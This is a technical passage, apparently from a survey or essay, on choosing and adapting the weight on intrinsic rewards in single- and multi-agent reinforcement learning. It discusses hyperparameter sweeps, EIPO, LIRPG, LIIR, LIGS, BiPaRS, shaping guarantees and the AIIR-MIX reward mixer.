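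Each coefficient needs several random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. The best of several noisy averages also tends to be inflated. Suppose six coefficients are equally good, win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each coefficient gets three seeds. The best of the six averages will exceed the true win rate by about 7 points on average. Retraining the winner on new seeds removes this bias. With ten new seeds, the total is 28 training runs.

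Values of λ should be compared only on extrinsic return, measured in test episodes without the bonus. The combined return is unsuitable because it rises with λ whenever the intrinsic return is positive. When several values perform equally well, within noise, the smallest positive one is usually best because it has the tightest bound.

Schäfer and colleagues object that a large search is itself a kind of exploration. It may find a coefficient that happens to steer agents towards the solution, and a paper that reports only the best runs then credits the method with what the search achieved. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues is open to this objection. On each Atari game, they searched six values of λ and four of another setting and plotted the best results, but they left the plain baseline at its default settings. For a second baseline, which received a constant bonus for staying alive,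 they tuned the bonus on two games and used the chosen value on all 15. Their method beat the plain baseline on every game, but some of the margin may come from the extra tuning.

The tasks in the sweep also need to resemble the target task. Schäfer and colleagues used a grid whose goal lies in the far corner, so exploring helps the agent reach it. They also built a hallway where the agent must stop at a goal and stay there, even though unexplored cells may lie beyond it. A coefficient that works in the grid may be too high for the hallway, where novelty draws the agent away from the goal.

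### What changes with a team

In a multi-agent team, the designer must also decide whether all agents share one λ. Tuning a separate coefficient for each agent by sweeping is often impractical, since six candidate values for each of five agents make 7,776 combinations to test. Designers usually compromise by using one λ for all agents, which works best when the agents have similar roles and observations.

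Agents that share one λ can still receive very different amounts of intrinsic reward. A scout that crosses the whole map may collect ten times as much novelty bonus as a guard at a door. Dividing each agent's bonus by its own standard deviation removes this difference, which amounts to giving the guard a coefficient ten times as large as the scout's. That may be a mistake, because the guard then receives as large a bonus for small changes near the door as the scout does for discovering a new area.

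Individual bonuses can also work against coordination. Takeuchi and Takadama warn that intrinsic rewards may keep agents from learning the behaviour needed for cooperation. Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about earlier methods that reward individuality. Their own method, *R3DM*, rewards agents for behaving according to distinct roles. A shared bonus avoids private incentives, but each agent then has less influence over the bonus it receives. If the bonus is averaged over eight agents, a discovery worth 1 to the agent that makes it adds only 0.125 to the shared bonus.

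The number of agents matters most when the formula sums intrinsic terms without averaging them. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each agent the team reward plus α times the sum of its influence on every teammate, with α in the role of λ. If a team grows from three agents to eight, each agent has seven teammates instead of two, so the bonus becomes 3.5 times as large for the same α and the same influence on each teammate. Dividing by the number of teammates would keep α comparable across team sizes.

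### MASER and LIGHT

Averaging doesn't settle the matter if the intrinsic reward enters the training in more than one place. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *MASER*, built a method on top of QMIX for sparse team rewards. It searches stored episodes for an observation with a high estimated value, makes this the agent's subgoal, and uses the negative distance to the subgoal as the agent's intrinsic reward. The mixing network trains on a team-level reward:

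R = r_ex + λ × (average of r_in,i over the N agents)

Each agent's own value network also trains on an individual reward:

r_i = w_i R + λ r_in,i

Here w_i is the agent's estimated share of the credit, and the shares add up to 1. The agent's intrinsic reward enters r_i twice, once inside R and once directly.

Jeon and colleagues set λ = 0.03 on all their SMAC maps, but its effect depends on team size. If all agents have equal shares, the extrinsic reward enters r_i with weight 1/N and the agent's own intrinsic reward with weight λ(1 + 1/N²). The ratio of the intrinsic weight to the extrinsic weight is λ(N + 1/N), which is 0.1 for three agents and about 0.24 for eight. Shares also differ within a team, and an agent with a share of 0.05 in a team of eight has a ratio of about 0.6. The agents with the least estimated credit therefore follow their private subgoals most strongly. These ratios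 follow from the two formulas, and Jeon and colleagues don't discuss them. A further coefficient, 0.001 on most maps, scales down the whole individual update.

The intrinsic reward looks modest beside the task reward. Jeon and colleagues train the distance to match a quantity of at most 2, so with their discount factor of 0.99 the intrinsic return lies roughly between −200 and 0. The coefficient of 0.03 reduces this to a range of 6, while winning a battle earns 200 and killing one enemy earns 10. But if the training code first rescaled the task rewards so that a win earned 20, that range would be almost a third of the reward for a win.

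MASER clearly outperformed five other methods on the harder sparse maps, with ten seeds each. Jeon and colleagues removed or changed several parts of the design, including how it picks subgoals, but they didn't vary λ. The results show that λ = 0.03 can work, but not how much worse 0.01 or 0.1 would be.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same team-level formula in LIGHT. Their intrinsic reward is higher when an agent's action preferences more closely match those of rules that represent human expertise, such as moving away instead of attacking when health is low. A second update trains each agent's value network on the intrinsic reward alone, with a coefficient of 0.02. Wu and colleagues don't report the value of λ or include a sensitivity test. They do show that removing the intrinsic reward lowered performance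 on two maps, but this in effect compares zero with only one other value.

LIGHT also beat LIIR and MASER on sparse-reward tasks. Wu and colleagues took the settings for these baselines from published code, so LIIR probably ran with a coefficient λ chosen for denser rewards, which may partly explain its poor results.

### LIIR and the Hanabi study

Du and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for LIIR, which trains its intrinsic rewards to raise the team's extrinsic return. Two reviewers asked how they had chosen λ. Du and colleagues replied that they had followed the single-agent work of Zheng and colleagues and that other values had made little difference, but they gave no figures.

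The precedent is weaker than it sounds because Zheng and colleagues searched for λ separately on each Atari game, and 0.01 was only one of their six candidates. The claim that λ mattered little is still plausible for LIIR, because a network that learns the intrinsic reward can partly make up for a low coefficient by producing larger outputs. A novelty bonus with a fixed formula can't adjust this way, so Du and colleagues' experience is no reason to skip the sweep for such a bonus.

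Jayakody and colleagues document their sweep much better in their Hanabi study. They tuned three weights, which sum to 1, over a coarse grid between 0.01 and 0.99 with three seeds. The best weights were 0.495 for the extrinsic reward, 0.01 for the learned intrinsic reward and 0.495 for the novelty bonus. Dividing by the extrinsic weight gives coefficients of about 0.02 for the learned reward and 1 for the novelty bonus.

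Jayakody and colleagues chose the smallest weight on their grid for the learned reward, both with the novelty bonus and without it. An even smaller weight might have worked better, and they acknowledge that finer tuning could help. The novelty bonus could take a large weight partly because it fades to almost nothing as training proceeds, so its influence declines even though its coefficient is fixed.

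On ten new seeds, the three-part sum beat training on the extrinsic reward alone (p = 0.013) and training with only the learned reward added (p = 0.011). The comparison with the novelty bonus alone was less clear (p = 0.061). The novelty bonus may therefore account for much of the improvement, and the study doesn't firmly establish that the learned reward provides any further benefit.

### A case from language models

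Training teams of language models on both team and individual rewards raises the same problem. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models in roles such as programmer and tester. Each agent received α times the team reward plus a local reward for its own part of the job, with α set to 1 "without further tuning". The local rewards come from hand-written checks rather than novelty, but the weights need to be chosen just as carefully.

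The effect of weighting the team and local rewards equally depends on how much the two overlap. In the programming task, the team reward is the share of tests that the program passes. The programmer's local reward gives 0.8 of its weight to the same pass rate, and 0.1 each to whether the code compiles and whether it runs. Adding the two rewards with equal weights gives the pass rate a weight of 1.8 and the two basic checks 0.2 in total. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a correct reference program passes the tests it wrote, which is a different goal from the team's. The same α therefore leaves the programmer almost fully aligned with the team reward and the tester much less so.

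Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which the team reward is 1 for success and the local reward only checks the output's format. Accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on path planning, but stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. Detailed local rewards were evidently not essential. Since the weight α stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show how much it matters.

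The training method can cancel the coefficient. It samples several candidate outputs for the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all four candidates fail the task, three have the right format, and the format check has a weight of 0.01. The rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, which normalise to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, the same values as with a weight of 1. The coefficient cancels in this way whenever the team reward is the same for every candidate, and the local reward alone then determines the update.

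Normalising across the whole team can also cause instability. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method that became stable only when each agent's results were compared with that agent's own reward statistics.

Some developers avoid choosing weights. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training every agent on one collective reward with no individual credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that send the same team reward to all agents, and one that adds an estimate of each agent's contribution. That estimate takes a lot of computation for large teams, because the number of possible subgroups to evaluate grows very quickly. These examples are a good reason to include λ = 0 in every sweep.

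### Strengths and costs of a fixed coefficient

The main advantage of a fixed coefficient is that people can read and check it. If the reward scales are frozen, one number describes the whole trade-off between novelty and success, and the bound on lost return applies directly. A designer can use the logged extrinsic and intrinsic returns of two saved policies to calculate the λ at which their ranking would reverse, without further training, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation from the same logs.

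The sweep takes the most compute, and it may need repeating when the intrinsic reward, the learning algorithm or the team size changes. Running 28 trials is feasible for a small simulation but may not be for a team of large language models, which may be why some researchers settle for a default of 1.

If only a narrow range of λ values works well in the sweep, training a second policy may be better than tuning λ more finely. Schäfer and colleagues trained one policy to explore with the combined reward and a second to learn from the first policy's experience using the extrinsic reward alone. This made the results less sensitive to λ, and in some cases the second policy needed up to about 40% less interaction with the environment. But training could become unstable when the two policies drifted apart, and Schäfer and colleagues tested the method only with single agents.

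A fixed coefficient λ has the same value in every state and at every stage of training, so the best value in a sweep is a compromise. That value may also not carry over to other tasks. In experiments with EIPO, a method that adjusts the weight of the intrinsic reward during training, no single λ suited every game.

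## Letting training adjust the coefficient

The best coefficient can change as a team learns. Before its first success, a team has little to learn from except novelty, but once it can do the task, the same novelty bonus may distract it from the task. Several methods therefore keep the sum r_ex + λ r_in and change λ during training, either on a preset schedule or in response to the agents' performance. Others hold λ fixed and train the intrinsic reward itself to raise extrinsic return.

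### Decay schedules

The simplest method lowers λ on a timetable. A linear schedule starts at λ_max, falls by the same amount at each training iteration i, and stays at λ_min from iteration I onwards:

λ(i) = λ_max − (λ_max − λ_min) × i/I

If λ falls linearly from 0.1 to 0 over 1,000 iterations, the agents train on r_ex alone from iteration 1,000, and the intrinsic reward no longer affects which policy is best. But it may already have done harm, because a team that has learned to wander can take a long time to unlearn it.

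A decay schedule is reasonable if the agents make their important discoveries early in training, while λ is still large. But a team that first succeeds at iteration 950 has only 5% of the original coefficient left to help it look for a better strategy. If the novelty bonus has also faded to a tenth of its starting size by then, the agents get 0.5% of the original incentive. This is a problem for tasks with several stages, such as a maze where a second locked door lies behind the first. Teams may have a similar problem, since joint exploration may become useful only after each agent has learned its own part.

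A designer can tie the schedule to results instead, for example by halving λ each time the win rate rises by 20 percentage points. The bonus then keeps its full weight at least until the agents start winning, but the designer has to choose thresholds as well as a coefficient.

### How EIPO sets the weight

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replaced the timetable with a rule that reacts to extrinsic return. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains two policies side by side. The mixed policy, π_mix, learns from both rewards, and the extrinsic policy, π_ex, learns from the task reward alone. The mixed policy has to solve a constrained problem:

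maximise J_ex(π_mix) + J_in(π_mix), subject to J_ex(π_mix) = max J_ex(π)

Under this constraint, intrinsic return only affects the choice among policies that are best at the task. No single per-step reward ranks all policies this way (see the second section). But EIPO can approximate this ranking because its reward changes during training.

Nobody knows the maximum in advance, so EIPO uses the extrinsic policy's return in its place. A multiplier α, which is never negative, sets the penalty for falling short of it:

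J_ex(π_mix) + J_in(π_mix) + α [J_ex(π_mix) − J_ex(π_ex)]

Collecting the terms that depend on the mixed policy gives a reward of (1 + α) r_ex + r_in. Dividing by 1 + α gives the weighted sum r_ex + λ r_in, with λ = 1/(1 + α). The intrinsic reward has its full weight of 1 at α = 0 and a weight of 0.2 at α = 4.

EIPO then adjusts the multiplier with a small step size β:

α ← α − β [J_ex(π_mix) − J_ex(π_ex)]

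Suppose the mixed policy earns an extrinsic return of 8, the extrinsic policy earns 10, and β is 0.1. Then α rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and λ falls from 0.67 to 0.59. If the mixed policy instead earns more than the extrinsic one, exploration is helping, so α falls and novelty gets more weight.

Collecting separate experience for each policy would double the amount needed, so EIPO alternates between two stages. In one stage, the extrinsic policy plays and the mixed policy learns from the result, and in the other they swap roles. The learning policy may choose actions with different probabilities from the playing one, so EIPO multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities and limits the ratio's effect. This approximation is accurate only while the two policies stay similar. A stage lasts until its objective stops improving, and α changes only after a stage that trained the mixed policy.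 Chen and colleagues found that swapping at every iteration hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn.

The formula λ = 1/(1 + α) also limits what EIPO can do. The weight never exceeds 1, so the designer still has to scale the intrinsic reward sensibly beforehand. It never quite reaches zero either, which Chen and colleagues give as the reason for a poor result in the racing game Enduro, where their curiosity reward conflicted strongly with the task. The constraint compares the mixed policy with whatever extrinsic policy training has found, so if neither policy ever scores, the difference is zero and α stays at its initial value.

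In a small navigation task, the adjustment worked as intended. A goal at the top of a map gave the extrinsic reward, while dots that changed position every episode kept the bottom corridor novel. The dots distracted an agent trained on a fixed sum of the two rewards, and it did worse than one trained on the extrinsic reward alone. Under EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO ended slightly ahead of extrinsic-only training, possibly because some extrinsic-only runs never found the goal.

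### EIPO on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. The intrinsic reward was the novelty bonus based on a randomly initialised network. They compared methods by the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method scores higher than a run of another on the same game, counting ties as half.

A fixed sum, using the single λ that worked best across games, beat extrinsic-only training with a probability of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus gave no clear improvement. EIPO beat extrinsic-only training with a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) and a linear decay schedule with a probability of 0.59.

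The probability of improvement ignores the size of a win, so the average scores are worth a look too. These five games show how much the results varied:

| Game | Extrinsic only | Fixed sum | Fixed sum, normalised r_ex | Decaying λ | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
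| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

EIPO and the decay schedule both used normalised extrinsic rewards, so the fairest baseline is the fixed sum that also used them. In Elevator Action, EIPO scored four times as much as that baseline. In James Bond, normalisation alone recovered most of the score lost to the bonus. In Gopher, normalisation cut the fixed sum's score by more than three quarters and seems to have hurt EIPO too.

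Chen and colleagues also looked separately at the 30 games where the fixed sum beat extrinsic-only training. They subtracted a random player's score from every score, then divided each result by the one for extrinsic-only training. EIPO's mean was 436, against 427 for the normalised fixed sum. Montezuma's Revenge accounts for nearly all of both means, because dividing by a score of 0.2 there turns 2,485 points into more than 12,000. The medians are more informative: 1.13 for EIPO, 1.05 for the normalised fixed sum and 1.22 for the original fixed sum. EIPO is roughly as good as a fixed sum on games where the bonus helps, and its advantage is mostly that it avoids harm on other games.

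A version of Schäfer and colleagues' two-policy method keeps the policies similar but doesn't constrain extrinsic return. When each was compared with extrinsic-only training, this version did no better than the normalised fixed sum, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. So similarity between the policies doesn't explain EIPO's gains by itself.

Chen and colleagues tried tuning λ for each game, testing five values on each of six games, but EIPO beat the tuned sums. No setting helped consistently. Making the two rewards about equal in size helped a lot in James Bond but hurt performance in Yars' Revenge. However, the grid was coarse. For James Bond it jumped from 0.25 to 23, so it could have missed a better constant in between.

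How α changed during training is better evidence for adjusting the weight. It rose in most games, as decay schedules assume, but fell in some. In Carnival, the score jumped near the end of training as α dropped, just when a decay schedule would have removed the bonus.

All of this evidence dates from 2022 and comes from single agents. Extending EIPO to a team raises two problems. First, the two joint policies have to stay similar, which gets harder as the team grows. If each of eight agents is 10% more likely to choose its action under one policy than under the other, the joint action is about 2.1 times as likely. Second, the shared reward doesn't show whose bonus caused a shortfall in extrinsic return. With one α for the team, a single agent distracted by its bonus would lower the intrinsic weight for everyone. Giving each agent its own α would require some way to estimate how much each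 agent's bonus contributed to the shortfall.

### Learning the intrinsic reward itself

EIPO adjusts a single coefficient and leaves the intrinsic reward unchanged. LIRPG, a single-agent method by Zheng and colleagues, instead keeps λ fixed and trains a network to produce an intrinsic reward that raises extrinsic return. It is a practical version of the optimal reward framework. The training is bilevel, with an inner step that trains the policy and an outer step that trains the reward.

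Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and η for those of the reward network. The inner step is an ordinary policy update on the combined reward:

θ' = θ + h G ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Here h is the learning rate and G is the discounted sum of r_ex + λ r_in from step t onwards. The gradient points in the direction that makes action a_t more likely, so a high G makes the agent take that action more often.

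The outer step changes η to raise J_ex. The reward network doesn't affect extrinsic return directly, since it only affects how the policy changes. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient in two:

∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ' J_ex × ∇_η θ'

The first factor measures how extrinsic return responds to the updated policy. The second measures how the updated policy responds to the reward network. Because r_ex doesn't depend on η, only the intrinsic part remains in the second factor:

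∇_η θ' = h λ [Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_in(s_i, a_i)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Computing the first factor strictly requires a new episode played with the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the difference in action probabilities between the old and updated policies.

A small example shows how the outer step changes the intrinsic rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which earns an extrinsic reward of 1, and action B, which earns nothing. A single parameter θ sets the probability of A, and at θ = 0 both actions are equally likely. Let h = 1 and λ = 0.1, with intrinsic rewards starting at zero. If the agent has just tried A, raising the intrinsic reward for A by one unit would increase θ' by another 0.05 and extrinsic return by about 0.012. If it has just tried B, raising the intrinsic reward for B by one unit would lower θ' by 0.05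 and extrinsic return by about 0.0125. The outer step therefore raises the intrinsic reward for A and lowers it for B.

In these equations, if the agent has never earned any extrinsic reward, the first factor is zero apart from noise, and the reward network has nothing to learn from. Bilevel training can spread the information from a success over many steps, but something else has to produce the first success. This is why Jayakody and colleagues paired a learned reward with a novelty bonus in Hanabi.

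The outer step also accounts for the effect of only one policy update. A reward for searching an empty corridor may help only after thousands of updates, and a gradient taken through a single update doesn't capture that benefit. LIRPG is therefore better suited to refining feedback about behaviour the agent has already tried than to starting long searches.

Because the second gradient includes the factor λ, a small coefficient slows the learning of the reward as well as reducing its effect. The candidate values of λ in the Atari experiments ranged from 0.003 to 0.05, so the raw outer gradient is about 17 times larger at the largest value than at the smallest. An optimiser that rescales gradients automatically, like the one Zheng and colleagues used, cancels much of this difference.

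The best settings from that search beat the plain baseline by more than 10% on nine of the 15 Atari games. A second set of experiments is more convincing, because Zheng and colleagues didn't tune LIRPG separately for each task. They used five simulated robots and made the extrinsic reward sparse by delivering it only every 20 steps. Over ten seeds, LIRPG clearly improved performance on four of the robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant.

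They also trained the robots on the learned reward alone. Performance stayed about the same on three of the five tasks, fell on one and rose on another, so the learned reward evidently captured much of the task. Its coefficient therefore means something different from that of a novelty bonus, where a higher λ makes the agent explore more.

### One intrinsic reward per agent

LIIR, by Du and colleagues, extends this approach to teams. Each agent i trains on its own proxy reward, r_ex + λ r_in,i. A proxy critic for each agent estimates the return from this sum and guides that agent's policy update, while a separate extrinsic critic estimates the team's return. The outer step applies the same chain rule to each agent and increases whatever intrinsic reward would have moved that agent's policy towards a higher team return.

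The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that these rewards change how credit is distributed without changing what the system optimises. That is true of the outer step, which optimises only extrinsic return. But the policies train on the proxy reward, and a short-sighted outer step doesn't guarantee that a policy with a high proxy return also has a high extrinsic return.

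Du and colleagues tested LIIR on four SMAC maps, two with teams of three and eight identical marines and two with mixed teams of five and eight units. LIIR outperformed independent learners, agents with a centralised critic, QMIX, and COMA, which estimates each agent's contribution by comparing its action with the alternatives. The paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers agreed that LIIR showed clear benefits but wanted tests in more domains. One reviewer noted that many of the learned reward curves overlapped, although LIIR was meant to give agents different feedback. Du and colleagues replied that most of those agents had similar observations.

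To show that the rewards made sense, the reply also reported the cosine similarity between the learned reward and the unit's health for attacks by units below half health. It averaged 0.55 on one map and 0.67 on another, which would mean that weaker units got less encouragement to attack. But cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average from either quantity, so even a constant positive reward would score about 0.87 if health were spread evenly between zero and half. A correlation coefficient would have been a better test. The results are easier to interpret in a simpler experiment, where two agents had to move numbers towards a target and LIIR learned to give different rewards to moves in the right and wrong directions.

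LIIR's early results didn't carry over to harder battles. *LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) tested it on five SMAC maps rated hard or super hard, and its win rate was negligible on all of them. The tests used only three seeds, and as a competing baseline, LIIR may not have had ideal settings. Still, the textbook also reports that newer methods often outperform it. LIIR is now useful mainly for its idea of training individual rewards to increase the team's return, which a designer can combine with a stronger learning algorithm.

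### Learning a weight for each state

A designer who already has a plausible extra reward may not want to learn a new one from nothing. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, kept the extra reward as given and learned how much to trust it in each situation. Their method, BiPaRS, trains an agent on

r_total = r_ex + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where f is the extra reward and z is a network that outputs its weight for each state and action. The outer step changes z to raise extrinsic return, as in LIRPG. The coefficient λ has in effect become a function, and it can be negative.

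Hu and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the outer gradient. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the system can directly calculate how the policy responds to them. The second differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. The third also tracks how the weights influenced earlier updates, which captures more of their long-term effect but requires more computation.

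The main experiments used cartpole, a task where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. With a helpful extra reward for correcting the pole's angle, the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 or 1.8 for the two versions that differentiate through policy updates. Hu and colleagues then reversed the extra reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it made the angle smaller. When this reward was simply added, the agent performed poorly throughout training. BiPaRS learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward for correcting the angle. The same two versions kept the pole up for around 180 steps, close to or above the agent's result without any extra reward. The version that takes the weights as an input reached about 130 steps in the continuous-action variant of the task.

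When a new policy started with the weights learned in that test, it learned faster and did better than the agent trained without extra rewards. BiPaRS also outperformed its baselines when the extra rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1, though it reached only about 150 to 170 steps.

But for rewards that were helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked better and faster than any version of BiPaRS. Separate weights for each state had an advantage only in the test where Hu and colleagues made the extra reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. This is a good reason to start with a single learned weight and add state-dependent weights only if the extra reward is reliable in some situations and misleading in others.

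These experiments also involved single agents. In a team, the weight could depend on the true state during training, so that a scout's novelty bonus would count in unexplored territory but not near the enemy. A hypernetwork mixer also lets the extrinsic reward's contribution vary.

### Learning when to add a reward

Mguni and colleagues designed LIGS for teams from the start. It adds another learning agent, the Generator, which observes the team and decides in which states to switch on an intrinsic reward. The Generator receives the team's combined reward plus a bonus when the team tries unfamiliar combinations of states and joint actions. It also receives a fixed penalty each time it switches on the intrinsic reward, which encourages it to intervene only where the benefit is large.

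The reward has a form that cancels over time, much like potential-based shaping. If g_t is the Generator's output at step t, the agents receive

F_t = g_t − g_(t−1)/γ

If the output is 0, then 1, then 0 again, with γ = 0.99, the agents receive 1 on the second step and about −1.01 on the third. After discounting, these become 0.99 and −0.99, which add up to zero. The Generator can therefore encourage the agents at a particular moment without changing which joint policy is best, as long as the output returns to zero and the agents receive the final deduction.

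Like potential-based shaping, the Generator's reward preserves every bad equilibrium, including the one in the button example. Mguni and colleagues state that any stable outcome of their system solves the team's task, but the cancellation alone doesn't imply this. The Generator can still help because its early bonus may change what the agents try before they can accurately estimate the later deduction.

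In one experiment, agents collected apples in a grid. They earned a reward only if they acted together next to an apple, and an agent that tried alone received a penalty. The Generator learned to switch on the intrinsic reward around an apple only when both agents were within two cells of it, which encouraged them to arrive together. In another experiment, agents could collect small rewards at the top of a map or coordinate to earn more at the bottom. LIGS quickly learned to guide them to the bottom, while MAPPO, a widely used method with a centralised critic, needed about 400,000 episodes to catch up. On a third task, which had a sparse reward, MAPPO did well without a Generator.

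LIGS also had the highest median win rates on the five harder SMAC maps. Its agents learned with MAPPO, so the most useful comparison is with plain MAPPO, which needed over a million extra steps to match LIGS on the Corridor map. The large gap between LIGS and LIIR is less informative because the two methods also use different underlying algorithms.

In these experiments, the Generator had only one value to choose from, and a fixed network turned that choice into a reward. LIGS therefore learned when to intervene, but not how large the reward should be. Its success suggests that learning the timing can be worthwhile even if the designer doesn't tune the size of the reward.

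### Guarantees for a reward that keeps changing

The potential in potential-based shaping can change during training without breaking the guarantee. Hu and colleagues describe a variant by Devlin and Kudenko that adds γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t), where t and t' are the times at which the agent reaches s and s'. The terms still cancel because the potential calculated when the agent reaches a state is used both when it enters that state and when it leaves.

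Multiplying the finished bonus by a changing weight breaks this cancellation. In the maze from the second section, stepping towards the exit earned 1.04 and stepping back earned −0.95. If a learned weight is 1 for approaching and 0.5 for retreating, the round trip earns 0.57 after discounting, while standing still for two steps at full weight earns only 0.10, so the agent has a reason to walk back and forth. Putting the weight z inside the potential, so that the bonus is γz(s')Φ(s') − z(s)Φ(s), restores the cancellation. The same change works for a decaying λ.

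The rest of this argument is derived in elementary steps from the same cancellation and is not a result from the papers above. It covers three ordinary parts of a training system that can undo a guarantee even when the formula is correct.

A replay buffer stores past steps so that the agents can learn from them again. If it stores rewards with the bonus already added, it will mix bonuses computed from different versions of the potential. An old step into a room may use a potential of 4 for that room, while a newer step out of it uses 6. An agent that learns from both will incur a loss of 1.98 for passing through the room, although neither version of the potential would produce that loss on its own. The system should store r_ex and whatever it needs to calculate the bonus, then compute the bonus with the current potential each time it samples a step. LIGS would need particular care because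 its bonus also depends on the Generator's previous output.

A critic trained on the combined reward takes time to adjust when λ changes. Suppose a corridor offers no extrinsic return but an intrinsic return of 30. With λ = 0.1, the critic values it at 3. If the designer then sets λ to zero, the critic still predicts 3 until further training corrects it, and the agents keep heading for the corridor. Separate critics for extrinsic and intrinsic returns avoid this delay, because the system can calculate V_ex + λ V_in with the new λ immediately. For this reason alone, I would use separate critics with any method that changes the coefficient.

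Normalisation can also break the cancellation. If the potential is 10 and the running divisor rises from 1 to 1.1 between entering a state and leaving it, about 0.9 of the bonus fails to cancel. Clipping the shaped reward can have a similar effect. A designer can avoid both problems by normalising the extrinsic reward with a frozen scale, then adding the potential-based bonus without further clipping or rescaling.

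The earlier bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) on lost extrinsic return is a weaker guarantee than exact invariance, but it is much more robust. It still holds if the reward keeps changing and a replay buffer contains old versions of it, as long as every version stays within δ of r_ex on every step. Zheng and colleagues bound LIRPG's intrinsic reward, so at λ = 0.05, the largest value in their Atari grid, the optimal policy for the combined reward loses at most 10 units of the clipped extrinsic reward when γ = 0.99.

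BiPaRS has no such limit unless the designer bounds both z and f. Any learned reward with unbounded outputs also lacks this limit. Bounding the output takes one line of code and keeps the coefficient meaningful.

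## Building a hypernetwork that mixes the rewards

BiPaRS always adds the extrinsic reward at full strength, but the hypernetwork mixer in Li and colleagues' AIIR-MIX can change how much each reward contributes. An attention network produces an intrinsic reward for each agent, and the mixer combines it with the team's extrinsic reward into the single number that agent trains on. Li and colleagues describe this as the first non-linear replacement for the sum.

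### How attention produces the intrinsic rewards

AIIR-MIX assumes that agents have very similar observations and actions when they work together. For each agent, a small network turns the agent's state (its health and position, for example) and its last action into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. AIIR-MIX then compares every pair of agents by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A softmax turns each agent's similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. AIIR-MIX uses these weights to average the whole team's embeddings, and a final layer converts the average into the agent's intrinsic reward.

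These formulas imply that the weights can't be very selective. An agent's similarity to itself is always 1, the maximum. In a team of five where the other four all have a similarity of 0, the agent's own embedding gets a weight of 0.40 and each teammate's gets 0.15. Even a teammate with the opposite embedding gets more than an eighth of the agent's own weight. The attention network therefore always includes some information from every teammate, even an irrelevant one.

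Similarity is also a questionable sign of contribution. One of the paper's four SMAC maps includes a Medivac, a flying unit that heals its teammates instead of shooting. Its actions differ from theirs, but its healing may decide the battle. The final layer can still learn to give the Medivac a high reward, because Li and colleagues train the intrinsic rewards to raise the team's extrinsic return, as in LIIR.

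### What the mixing equation can express

The hypernetwork reads r_ex and passes it through separate linear layers, which output two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, and two sets of biases, b₁ and b₂. The mixer uses them to calculate each agent's combined reward:

r_total,i = r_in,i W₁W₂ + b₁W₂ + b₂

Each agent's critic trains on this reward. A separate critic, shared by the whole team, estimates the extrinsic return.

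The equation has no activation function, the bend that normally sits between two layers of a neural network, and the text around it doesn't mention one either. Value mixers usually have one. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) writes out QMIX's mixer as

Q_tot = elu(Q W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

where Q is the list of the agents' values and ELU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards −1. Bista gives code for a similar mixer with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Without the ELU, the QMIX formula has the same form as the one for AIIR-MIX. A working version of AIIR-MIX may well include an activation, but the paper doesn't link to code that would settle the matter. The following analysis is a derivation from the printed equation and doesn't appear in the paper.

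For any given r_ex, the weights and biases are fixed numbers, so the output is affine in r_in:

r_total = a(r_ex) r_in + c(r_ex)

The scale a is W₁W₂, and the offset c is b₁W₂ + b₂. The mixer is non-linear in the two rewards together because it multiplies r_in by a, which depends on r_ex. But for any fixed team reward, it is a weighted sum with a constant added.

The mixer is also less flexible than you might expect from its size. Because the hypernetwork's layers are linear, every entry of W₁ and W₂ is a straight-line function of r_ex. The product of two such functions is a quadratic, and so is a sum of these products. Both a and c are therefore quadratics in r_ex with three coefficients each, so six numbers describe any function the mixer can express. A mixer with 64 hidden units can express exactly the same functions as one with two.

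A quadratic can distort rewards at the ends of its input range. Suppose training produces an offset of r_ex − 0.1 r_ex². A partial success worth 5 to the team then adds 2.5 to each agent's reward, while a victory worth 10 adds nothing. This problem is especially likely with rare, large rewards, because few of them appear in training and the squared term grows fastest at large values.

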